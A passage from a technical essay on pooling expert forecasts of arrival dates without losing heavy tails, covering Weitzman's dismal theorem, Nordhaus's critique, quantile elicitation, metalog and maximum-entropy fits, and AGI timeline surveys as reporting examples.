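Let C be consumption about two centuries from now, net of climate damage, as a fraction of today's. Weitzman asks how much consumption people should give up today to guarantee one extra unit then. In a standard model of risk aversion, an extra unit then is worth C^(−η) times as much as one today, where η measures risk aversion and is often about 2. If C = 0.1 and η = 2, the extra unit is worth 100 times as much. Apart from a discount for time, the amount people should give up is the expected value of C^(−η). If Y = ln C, this is the expected value of e^(−ηY), and e^(−ηY) grows exponentially as Y falls.

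If Y is Gaussian with a known mean m and standard deviation s, the expected value is exp(−ηm + η²s²/2), which is finite. But when s has to be estimated from limited evidence, averaging over its possible values turns the Gaussian into a Student t distribution, which has power-law tails, much as averaging over an unknown yearly chance produces the Lomax. In the tail, the value grows exponentially while the probability shrinks only like a power, so the expected value is infinite for any finite amount of evidence.

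Weitzman makes the answer finite by setting a floor under consumption, below which society doesn't survive, and linking it to the value people put on survival. With η = 2, a value of 100 times annual consumption implies a floor at about 1% of today's consumption, where an extra unit of consumption is worth 10,000 times as much as today. A value of 1,000 times implies a floor at 0.1%, where an extra unit is worth a million times as much. His dismal theorem states that as the value put on survival rises without limit, so does the amount people should give up today. He concludes that vague probabilities of disaster should count for more in the analysis than precise ones.

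His own climate figures are deliberately rough. From 22 published studies and an allowance for gases released by thawing soils, he estimates about a 5% chance that doubling greenhouse gases eventually warms the planet by more than 10°C, and about a 1% chance that it does so by more than 20°C.

### Nordhaus's objections

*An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009) concludes that Weitzman made an important point about choosing distributions, but that the theorem needs conditions many uncertain situations don't meet. The 2010 paper develops several objections.

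One of Nordhaus's objections is that the assumed risk aversion is absurd near zero consumption. It implies that the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the probability of a hit, even 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus would treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

Nordhaus also argues that a heavy tail produces an infinite expectation only if it is heavy relative to risk aversion. If the chance that consumption C falls below a fraction c of today's level shrinks like c^a, the expected value of C^(−η), where η measures risk aversion, is finite whenever a is greater than η. He estimated a from falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The exponent was 4.2 for all disasters in the sample and 2.4 (standard error 0.75) for falls of more than 70%.

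He concludes that with an exponent of 3, the theorem would need a risk aversion of at least 4. The threshold seems to be 3 instead, because his formula uses the exponent of the density, which is one less than the exponent of the cumulative probability he estimated. With η = 2 the expected value is still finite, but the estimate for the worst disasters leaves little margin. National disasters are also an imperfect guide, because a ruined country can trade with its neighbours and receive aid, which would be much harder in a global disaster.

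Nordhaus also objects to how Weitzman combined the 22 studies. Weitzman averaged them, which amounts to a linear pool. Nordhaus argues that if the studies are independent estimates of one quantity, averaging their upper limits exaggerates the uncertainty. For example, averaging the 95% limits from a sample of 10 observations and one of 10,000 gives a limit more than ten times too high. Weitzman replies in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) that most of the studies are better seen as different models than as repeated measurements. Even if Nordhaus's method cut the chance of warming above 6.4°C from 5% to 2%, he adds, a 2% chance would still be disturbing. This is the same dispute as the earlier one over whether the linear pool of A, B and C is too wide.

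Nordhaus also uses 400,000 years of ice-core data to argue that doubling carbon dioxide can't warm the planet by more than about 12°C, which would rule out an infinite result. Weitzman had anticipated this kind of reply. Even with a limit on temperature, nobody knows how much damage the hottest outcomes would do. Any cut-off also replaces infinity with a large number that depends on where the analyst sets the cut-off, as with the limit on the debt's growth.

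Nordhaus's most useful objection for decisions is that the theorem doesn't consider policies. An infinite expected loss can't help us choose between actions unless some action changes it. If no available policy could stop the very largest asteroids, the chance of one hitting doesn't affect which policy to choose, however much it adds to the expected loss. A planner should therefore compare the tails of the loss distribution with and without each action.

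The infinity is a weak reason to act, since it depends on how a utility function behaves at levels of consumption nobody has experienced. The sensitivity to the floor is a better reason, and it remains when the infinity is removed. Weitzman (2011) restated the case and wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics.

### Doubtful tails and thin tails

A sceptic could accept all this and still want to discard the tails that forecasters report, because they may be mostly noise. Respondents in the surveys rounded their answers, changed them when the questionnaire's bins changed, and sometimes typed a billion years. C may not have thought seriously about whether the chance of waiting more than a century is 4% or 1%.

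But a Gaussian also implies a tail belief that nobody stated, that the pool's chance of a wait beyond 100 years is 0.03%. If an analyst thinks the Gaussian's 0.03% and the lognormals' 1.5% are equally likely to be right, the analyst should use the average, about 0.75%, which is roughly 26 times the Gaussian's figure. Even a 2% chance that the lognormals are right would double the Gaussian's figure.

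Evidence for a thin tail could include a latest possible date, a delay made up of many independent stages, or a long record of similar events without extreme waits. To favour 0.03% over 1.5% by a factor of 20, the record would need about 200 comparable cases, each followed for a century, with no wait longer than 100 years. With 31 such cases, the factor would be only about 1.6.

Doubt can also lower a tail probability. If C's reported standard deviation came from a careless answer or a computer's cut-off date, the heavy tail built from it may be too heavy. In the railway example, the analyst can handle both kinds of doubt by averaging the probabilities, because the payoff is fixed and only the average matters. The debt is harder to handle because the curve with the heaviest tail will dominate the average, even if the analyst thinks that curve is very unlikely.

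Nordhaus's earthquake example suggests repeating the calculation with the latest date set at 100, 200 and 1,000 years to see whether the preferred decision changes. The railway decision stays the same because the payoff depends only on whether the wait exceeds 30 years. The decision about the uncapped debt does change, and more care with A, B and C's means and variances won't prevent that. The borrower would do better to negotiate a limit on the debt.

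## What should be asked for and reported so that the tail survives?

The easiest way to learn C's chance of a wait longer than 100 years is to ask C for it. If A, B and C each state that probability, the average of the three answers is exactly the linear pool's probability, and nobody has to fit a curve. Their means and variances show only that the same probability is at most 7.0%. Other summaries preserve other parts of a forecast:

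| What each forecaster reports | What we can work out for the pool | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance | Its mean and variance, and a ceiling on each tail probability | The shape |
| Probabilities at fixed dates | Its probability at those dates | The shape between the dates and after the last one |
| Quantiles | A range for its probability at any date | The shape between the quantiles and after the last one |
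| Probability of never | Its probability of never | When the event happens, if it does |
| Mean and variance of log time | Its mean and variance of log time | The shape on a log scale |
| L-moments (averages taken from ordered random draws) | Its mean | Its spread and shape |
| Full distribution | Everything | Nothing |

Suppose all three forecasts are lognormal and each forecaster reports 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. A's are 1.7, 4.3 and 10.7 years, B's are 3.7, 10 and 27, and C's are 10.7, 32 and 96. C gives a 5% chance to a wait beyond 96 years, and A and B each give at most 5%, so the pool's chance is between 1.7% and 5%. This range is narrower than the means and variances allow, but the quantiles alone don't determine the chance exactly.

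Averaging the experts' quantiles doesn't solve the problem. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) compared ways of combining experts' judgments in 49 studies and found that, with equal weights, taking the median of the pooled distribution gave a prediction error 29% smaller than averaging the experts' medians. This result concerns the centre of the distribution, so it is little evidence about the tail, but it is a reason to collect enough from each expert to build a distribution.

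Asking for probabilities by fixed dates also has a drawback, because it tends to produce later forecasts than asking for years, as it did in the survey of AI researchers. An organiser with time for a second question could ask each person both ways, show them any contradiction and let them resolve it.

The mean and variance of ln T pool by the same formulas as those of T. These log moments also stay finite for many forecasts whose ordinary variance is infinite, including the Lomax forecast with α = 1.5. If A, B and C had reported log moments, a single lognormal fitted to the pooled pair would give a 1.6% chance of a wait beyond 100 years. Three separate lognormals give 1.5%, while the single Gaussian fitted in years gives only 0.03%. But few people can state the standard deviation of a logarithm without help, so log moments suit simulations better than questionnaires.

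### Asking about "whether" before "when"

In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of AI experts called LEAP, split its question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in two. It first asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists. Then it asked when that would happen, assuming it did. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert answered 80% to the first question. For the second, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, also answered 80%, with a median year of 2047.

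Quoting only "2050" suggests an even chance by that date. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by the 80% gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100, so the overall median falls between 2050 and 2065. This treats the median answers as if one expert had given them all, which is only roughly right. The two-part format also keeps the other 20%, which a mean and standard deviation of the conditional dates would drop.

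That 20% includes arrival after 2100 and worlds where such systems exist but most of the panel won't call them AGI, so it isn't the probability that the event never happens. A third question, about the chance that it never happens, would separate these cases. The write-up should also make clear that this is a forecast of what panellists will agree on, not of AI itself. The institute had to revise an earlier LEAP report and its forum post *Introducing LEAP* after misdescribing forecasts of this kind.

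Reports usually have room for only a few numbers, so for the survey of AI researchers, Adamczewski recommends giving the dates by which the pooled probability reaches 20% and 80%, instead of the median alone. If there is more room, he adds the range of individual opinion. His 20% date is 2048, and the middle half of respondents gave probabilities between 1% and 60% for that year. Earlier reports on the survey drew a 95% confidence band around the average curve. That band shows how precisely the survey measured the average, and it is far narrower than the spread of individual forecasts, which would fill almost the whole plot. For a reader who cares about long waits, even the 80% date is too early, and a third point at a much later date would add only one clause.

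Individual forecasts are also worth publishing. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that uncertainty within each expert's forecast and disagreement between experts each made up about half of the total variation. In the pool of A, B and C, disagreement makes up 41%. If a report gives only the pooled curve, readers can't tell whether a long tail comes from the experts' own uncertainty or from disagreement between them, and they can't reweight the experts if they trust some more than others.

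### Maximum entropy between quantiles

If a forecaster reports quantiles, the maximum-entropy distribution spreads the probability evenly between each quantile and the next, so its density is a set of flat steps. C puts 45% of the probability between 32 and 96 years, and nothing in C's answers favours one part of that interval over another, so each year gets 0.7%. C's density drops from 2.1% a year to 0.7% at the median, which C surely didn't intend, but the distribution still matches every quantile C reported.

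The maximum-entropy rule fails again beyond the last quantile. Spreading a probability p evenly over w years adds p ln(w/p) to the entropy, which grows without limit as w increases. So C's last 5% has no maximum-entropy shape until somebody chooses a latest date.

Analysts using Roger Cooke's Classical Model, a widely used method for combining experts' judgments, make that choice with a formula, which Hanea and Nane (2021) describe in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*. They take the lowest 5% quantile given by any expert, L, and the highest 95% quantile, U, and extend the range from L to U at each end by k% of U − L, where k is usually 10. They then spread each expert's last 5% of probability evenly from that expert's own 95% quantile to the common upper limit, and put none beyond it.

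For A, B and C, L is 1.7 years and U is 96, so with k = 10 the upper limit is 96 + 9.4 = 105.4 years. (The lower limit would be almost eight years ago, so we set it to today.) The table shows the pool for several values of k:

| k | Latest possible date (years) | Pool's chance beyond 100 years | Beyond 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 101 | 0.3% | 0 |
| 10% | 105 | 1.2% | 0 |
| 100% | 190 | 3.4% | 0 |
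| 200% | 285 | 3.9% | 1.8% |

The experts' answers are the same in every row. At 10%, the figure for 100 years happens to be close to the lognormals' 1.5%. But at 200 years, the chance can be zero or eighteen times the lognormals' 0.1%, depending only on the percentage.

The method also makes each forecaster's fitted tail depend on who else is on the panel, even if they forecast independently. With k = 10, the last 5% of A's fitted distribution runs from 10.7 to 105 years because C is on the panel. This raises the distribution's mean from 5 years to 7.7 and gives A a 0.3% chance of a wait beyond a century. Without C, the latest date would have been about 30 years, and A's chance of a longer wait would have been zero.

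Cooke designed the extension for scoring experts, not for describing tails. The method gives experts test questions with known answers and weights each expert by two scores, one for how well the answers fit the stated quantiles and one for how concentrated the distributions are. The second score needs a finite range, and Cooke, *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, lists "tail insensitive" among this score's merits. The first score checks how often outcomes fall above the 95% quantile, but not how far above. Over ten test questions, a well-calibrated expert should expect an average of only 0.5 outcomes above that quantile, so the test gives little information about the top 5% in any case.

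Hanea and Nane report that 73% of the 322 experts in the older studies scored below 0.05, meaning that chance would rarely produce so poor a fit between their quantiles and the outcomes. In the studies since 2006, according to Cooke, only 140 of 530 experts scored above 0.05. The probability that the outcome falls below C's 95% quantile of 96 years may therefore be a good deal less than 95%.

Hanea and Nane prefer flat steps to a fitted family because a family adds information that the expert may not share. This argument holds between the quantiles, but beyond the last quantile a flat step with a hard edge also adds a lot of information, because it assigns zero probability to every date after the edge.

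### Smooth curves and a second look

Other methods draw a smooth curve through all the answers. The metalog distributions, which Keelin (2016), in *The Metalog Distributions*, introduced, start from the logistic distribution, a bell curve with exponential tails. Its quantile function is a + b ln(u/(1 − u)), where u is the cumulative probability. A metalog lets a and b vary with u. With three answers, the quantile function is

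Q(u) = a₁ + a₂ ln(u/(1 − u)) + a₃(u − ½) ln(u/(1 − u))

Each answer gives one linear equation in the three coefficients, so a spreadsheet can solve for them. If dates can't be negative, the analyst fits the same formula to ln T instead, and the curve then starts at zero.

Taking logarithms also changes the tail. As u approaches 1, Q(u) grows like (a₂ + a₃/2) ln(1/(1 − u)). The tail is therefore exponential if Q is a number of years, but a power law with exponent 1/(a₂ + a₃/2) if Q is the log of the number of years. An analyst who ticks the box for "no negative values" gets the log version and so has chosen a heavy tail, perhaps without noticing.

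Perepolkin, Lindström and Sahlin (2025), in *Quantile-Parameterized Distributions for Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, review a whole class of such curves. In the Myerson distribution, one of the oldest, a standard bell curve called the kernel controls the tails, and an analyst can replace the usual normal kernel with a logistic or a Cauchy one (the Cauchy has power-law tails). All the curves below pass exactly through C's three quantiles:

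| Curve through 10.7, 32 and 96 years | Beyond 100 years | Beyond 200 years | Beyond 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat steps, k = 10% | 2.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Metalog in years | 4.3% | 0.06% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Myerson, normal kernel (here a lognormal) | 4.4% | 0.3% | 10⁻⁷ |
| Metalog in log years (here the same as a logistic kernel) | 4.5% | 0.7% | 0.01% |
| Myerson, Cauchy kernel | 4.8% | 3.0% | 1.6% |

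At 100 years, only four years past C's last answer, the smooth curves almost agree. At 200 they differ by a factor of fifty.

C could say which curve is right, or at least which are absurd. Many elicitation protocols include a step for this, among them the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a procedure for obtaining probability distributions from groups of experts. Perepolkin and colleagues, citing Gosling's 2018 account, write that the analyst picks a distribution that fits the stated quantiles reasonably well and then checks the choice with the expert. For a forecast of a date, the useful check is to read back a probability that the expert never gave. The analyst might tell C that the lognormal implies about a 1 in 330 chance of a wait beyond 200 years and the Cauchy curve about 1 in 33, and ask which sounds closer. If neither does, C can give another number and the analyst can refit.

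The same step would have caught the worst fits in the survey of AI researchers, where the respondents never saw their curves. It works less well for tiny probabilities. Hanea and Nane report that experts asked about extreme percentages sometimes give 0% as their 5% quantile or 100% as their 95% quantile. They suggest rephrasing the questions in relative frequencies, but this only sometimes helps. C can probably tell 1 in 33 from 1 in 330, but probably not 1 in 140 from 1 in 330. If C can't, it is more honest to keep both curves.

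### L-moments

Someone who runs a simulation can report L-moments, which are less sensitive than the variance to a few enormous values. The first L-moment, λ₁, is the mean. The second, λ₂, is half the expected gap between two independent draws. Because the gap isn't squared, λ₂ is finite whenever the mean is. The Lomax forecast with α = 1.5 and β = 10 has an infinite variance, but its λ₁ is 20 years and its λ₂ is 15 years. If a simulation of it records every date past 1,000 years as 1,000, λ₂ is 13.0 and the standard deviation is 54. With a cut-off at 100,000 years, λ₂ is 14.8 and the standard deviation is 197.

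Hosking (2003), in *Distributions with Maximum Entropy Subject to Constraints on Their L-moments*, worked out which distribution has maximum entropy when the first few L-moments are fixed. He wrote the entropy in terms of the quantile function, as the average of ln Q′(u), where Q′ is the slope of Q. An L-moment is a weighted average of the same slope, with polynomial weights. Maximising then makes Q′(u) one over a polynomial. For future dates only, with λ₁ and λ₂ fixed, the answer is

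Q′(u) = 1/((1 − u)(a₁ + a₂u))

For a quantity that can't be negative, λ₂ always lies between zero and λ₁, and a solution exists for every λ₂ in that range. The fit therefore doesn't fail when the standard deviation exceeds the mean, as a fit to the mean and variance does.

Hosking shows that whenever the range is unlimited, his distribution has an exponential tail, not a heavy one, however many L-moments are fixed. Fitted to the Lomax forecast's first two L-moments, 20 and 15, it gives a 4.0% chance of a wait beyond 100 years, when the true chance is 2.7%. It understates the chance of much longer waits, giving 0.017% instead of 0.099% beyond 1,000 years, and about 1 in 4 trillion instead of 1 in 11,000 beyond 5,000 years.

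Fixing less can give a heavier tail. Another of Hosking's examples fixes only the expected values of the middle two of four random draws and leaves the range unlimited in both directions. The maximum-entropy distribution then has tails like a Cauchy's, and its mean doesn't exist. If those expected values are 10 and 20 years, the distribution gives a 2.2% chance of a wait beyond a century and a 15% chance that the event happened before today. Hosking describes the maximum-entropy rule only as a convenient way to turn L-moments into a distribution, to be judged by how well the result works in practice.

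### Constraints on the tail itself

An analyst who cares about the tail can put it into the constraints. *Tail Risk Constraints and Maximum Entropy* (Geman, Geman and Taleb, 2014) does this for investment returns. Banks often limit the probability of losing more than some amount and the average loss when that happens. The paper fixes both and looks for the distribution with the most entropy. Under those two constraints alone, no such distribution exists, because nothing limits the profits on the other side. Fixing the overall mean as well gives two exponential curves joined at the loss limit.

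For arrival times, the long tail is on the right and today's date limits the left, so two numbers about late arrival are enough. Suppose C reports a 5% chance of a wait beyond 96 years and, in those cases, an average wait of 131 years. The maximum-entropy tail is exponential, with an average of 35 years beyond year 96. The chance of a wait beyond 200 years is then 5% × e^(−104/35) = 0.26%.

Geman and colleagues also show how to get a power law, by fixing the average of a logarithm. The derivation is short for arrival times. Suppose that T is at least t₀, and that the only other known fact is the average of ln(T/t₀), written A. With one multiplier for the total probability and one for A, setting the derivative to zero gives

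−ln p(t) − 1 + λ₀ + λ₁ ln(t/t₀) = 0

so p(t) is proportional to t^(λ₁). It integrates to 1 only if λ₁ is below −1. Writing λ₁ as −(1 + α),

P(T > t) = (t₀/t)^α, with α = 1/A

This is the Pareto distribution, the simplest power law. ln(T/t₀) then has an exponential distribution with rate α, so α is 1 divided by the mean of ln(T/t₀).

For C, suppose t₀ is 96 years and the slowest 5% of cases have a geometric mean of 127 years. Then A = ln(127/96) = 0.28 and α = 3.6, and the chance of a wait beyond 200 years is 5% × (96/200)^3.6, or 0.36%. The arithmetic mean of 131 years and the geometric mean of 127 both come from the same lognormal forecast, which gives 0.30%, so either mean works well at 200 years. The chance of a wait beyond 1,000 years is 1 in 3 trillion using the arithmetic mean and 1 in 90,000 using the geometric mean.

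The Pareto argument is safer for the far tail than for a whole forecast, because its result depends heavily on t₀. If t₀ is one year and C reports the lognormal's average log time, α is 0.29 and the chance of a wait beyond 100 years is 26%, which is above the 20% maximum for any distribution with C's mean and variance. If t₀ is 25 years and α is 8/3, the Pareto matches C's mean and standard deviation and is identical to the earlier forecast of 25 years of groundwork followed by a Lomax wait.

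### When only means and variances are left

Often the forecasters are out of reach and the table is all there is. An analyst can still avoid inventing a thin tail:

1. Find out whether the numbers leave out a probability of never and whether a simulation cut off late dates. If the documentation doesn't settle this, repeat the later steps with a few plausible probabilities of never.
2. Keep the forecasters separate.
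3. Compute each forecaster's ceiling at the dates that matter for the decision, and average the ceilings.
4. Fit at least one thin-tailed and one heavy-tailed family to each forecaster, using future dates only. A truncated Gaussian works if the standard deviation is below the mean, and a gamma works in any case. If a forecaster might have had two scenarios in mind, fit a curve with two peaks as well.
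5. Average the fitted probabilities at each date.
6. Report the range of the results beside the ceiling.

For A, B and C the steps give:

| Shape | Beyond 100 years | Beyond 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| Three truncated Gaussians | 1.5% | 0.002% |
| Three lognormals | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| Three Paretos (earliest dates 3.3, 7.7 and 25 years) | 0.9% | 0.13% |
| Lognormals for A and B, two scenarios for C | 4% | practically 0 |
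| Ceiling | 7.0% | 1.2% |

The Paretos have the heaviest tails in the table but the lowest chance of exceeding 100 years, so an analyst who looked only at that date could rank the families' tails in the wrong order. A fair report would give a chance of roughly 1% to 4% for more than 100 years, with a ceiling of 7.0%, and at most about 0.1% for more than 200 years, with a ceiling of 1.2%. It would also state that all these figures assume the event is certain to happen eventually.

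That last assumption can matter more than the others. If C's mean and standard deviation leave out a 5% chance that the event never happens, then with lognormals the pool's chance that it hasn't happened within 100 years rises from 1.5% to 3.1%, and within 200 years from 0.1% to 1.8%. The 200-year figure is above the ceiling because the ceiling came from numbers that left out the possibility that the event never happens.

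The ceilings also show that C is the expert to contact if one more question is possible, because A and B together can add at most 0.3 percentage points to the pool's chance of a wait beyond 100 years, whatever their curves look like. If C replies that the chance of such a wait is 4%, the pool's chance is between 1.3% and 1.6%.
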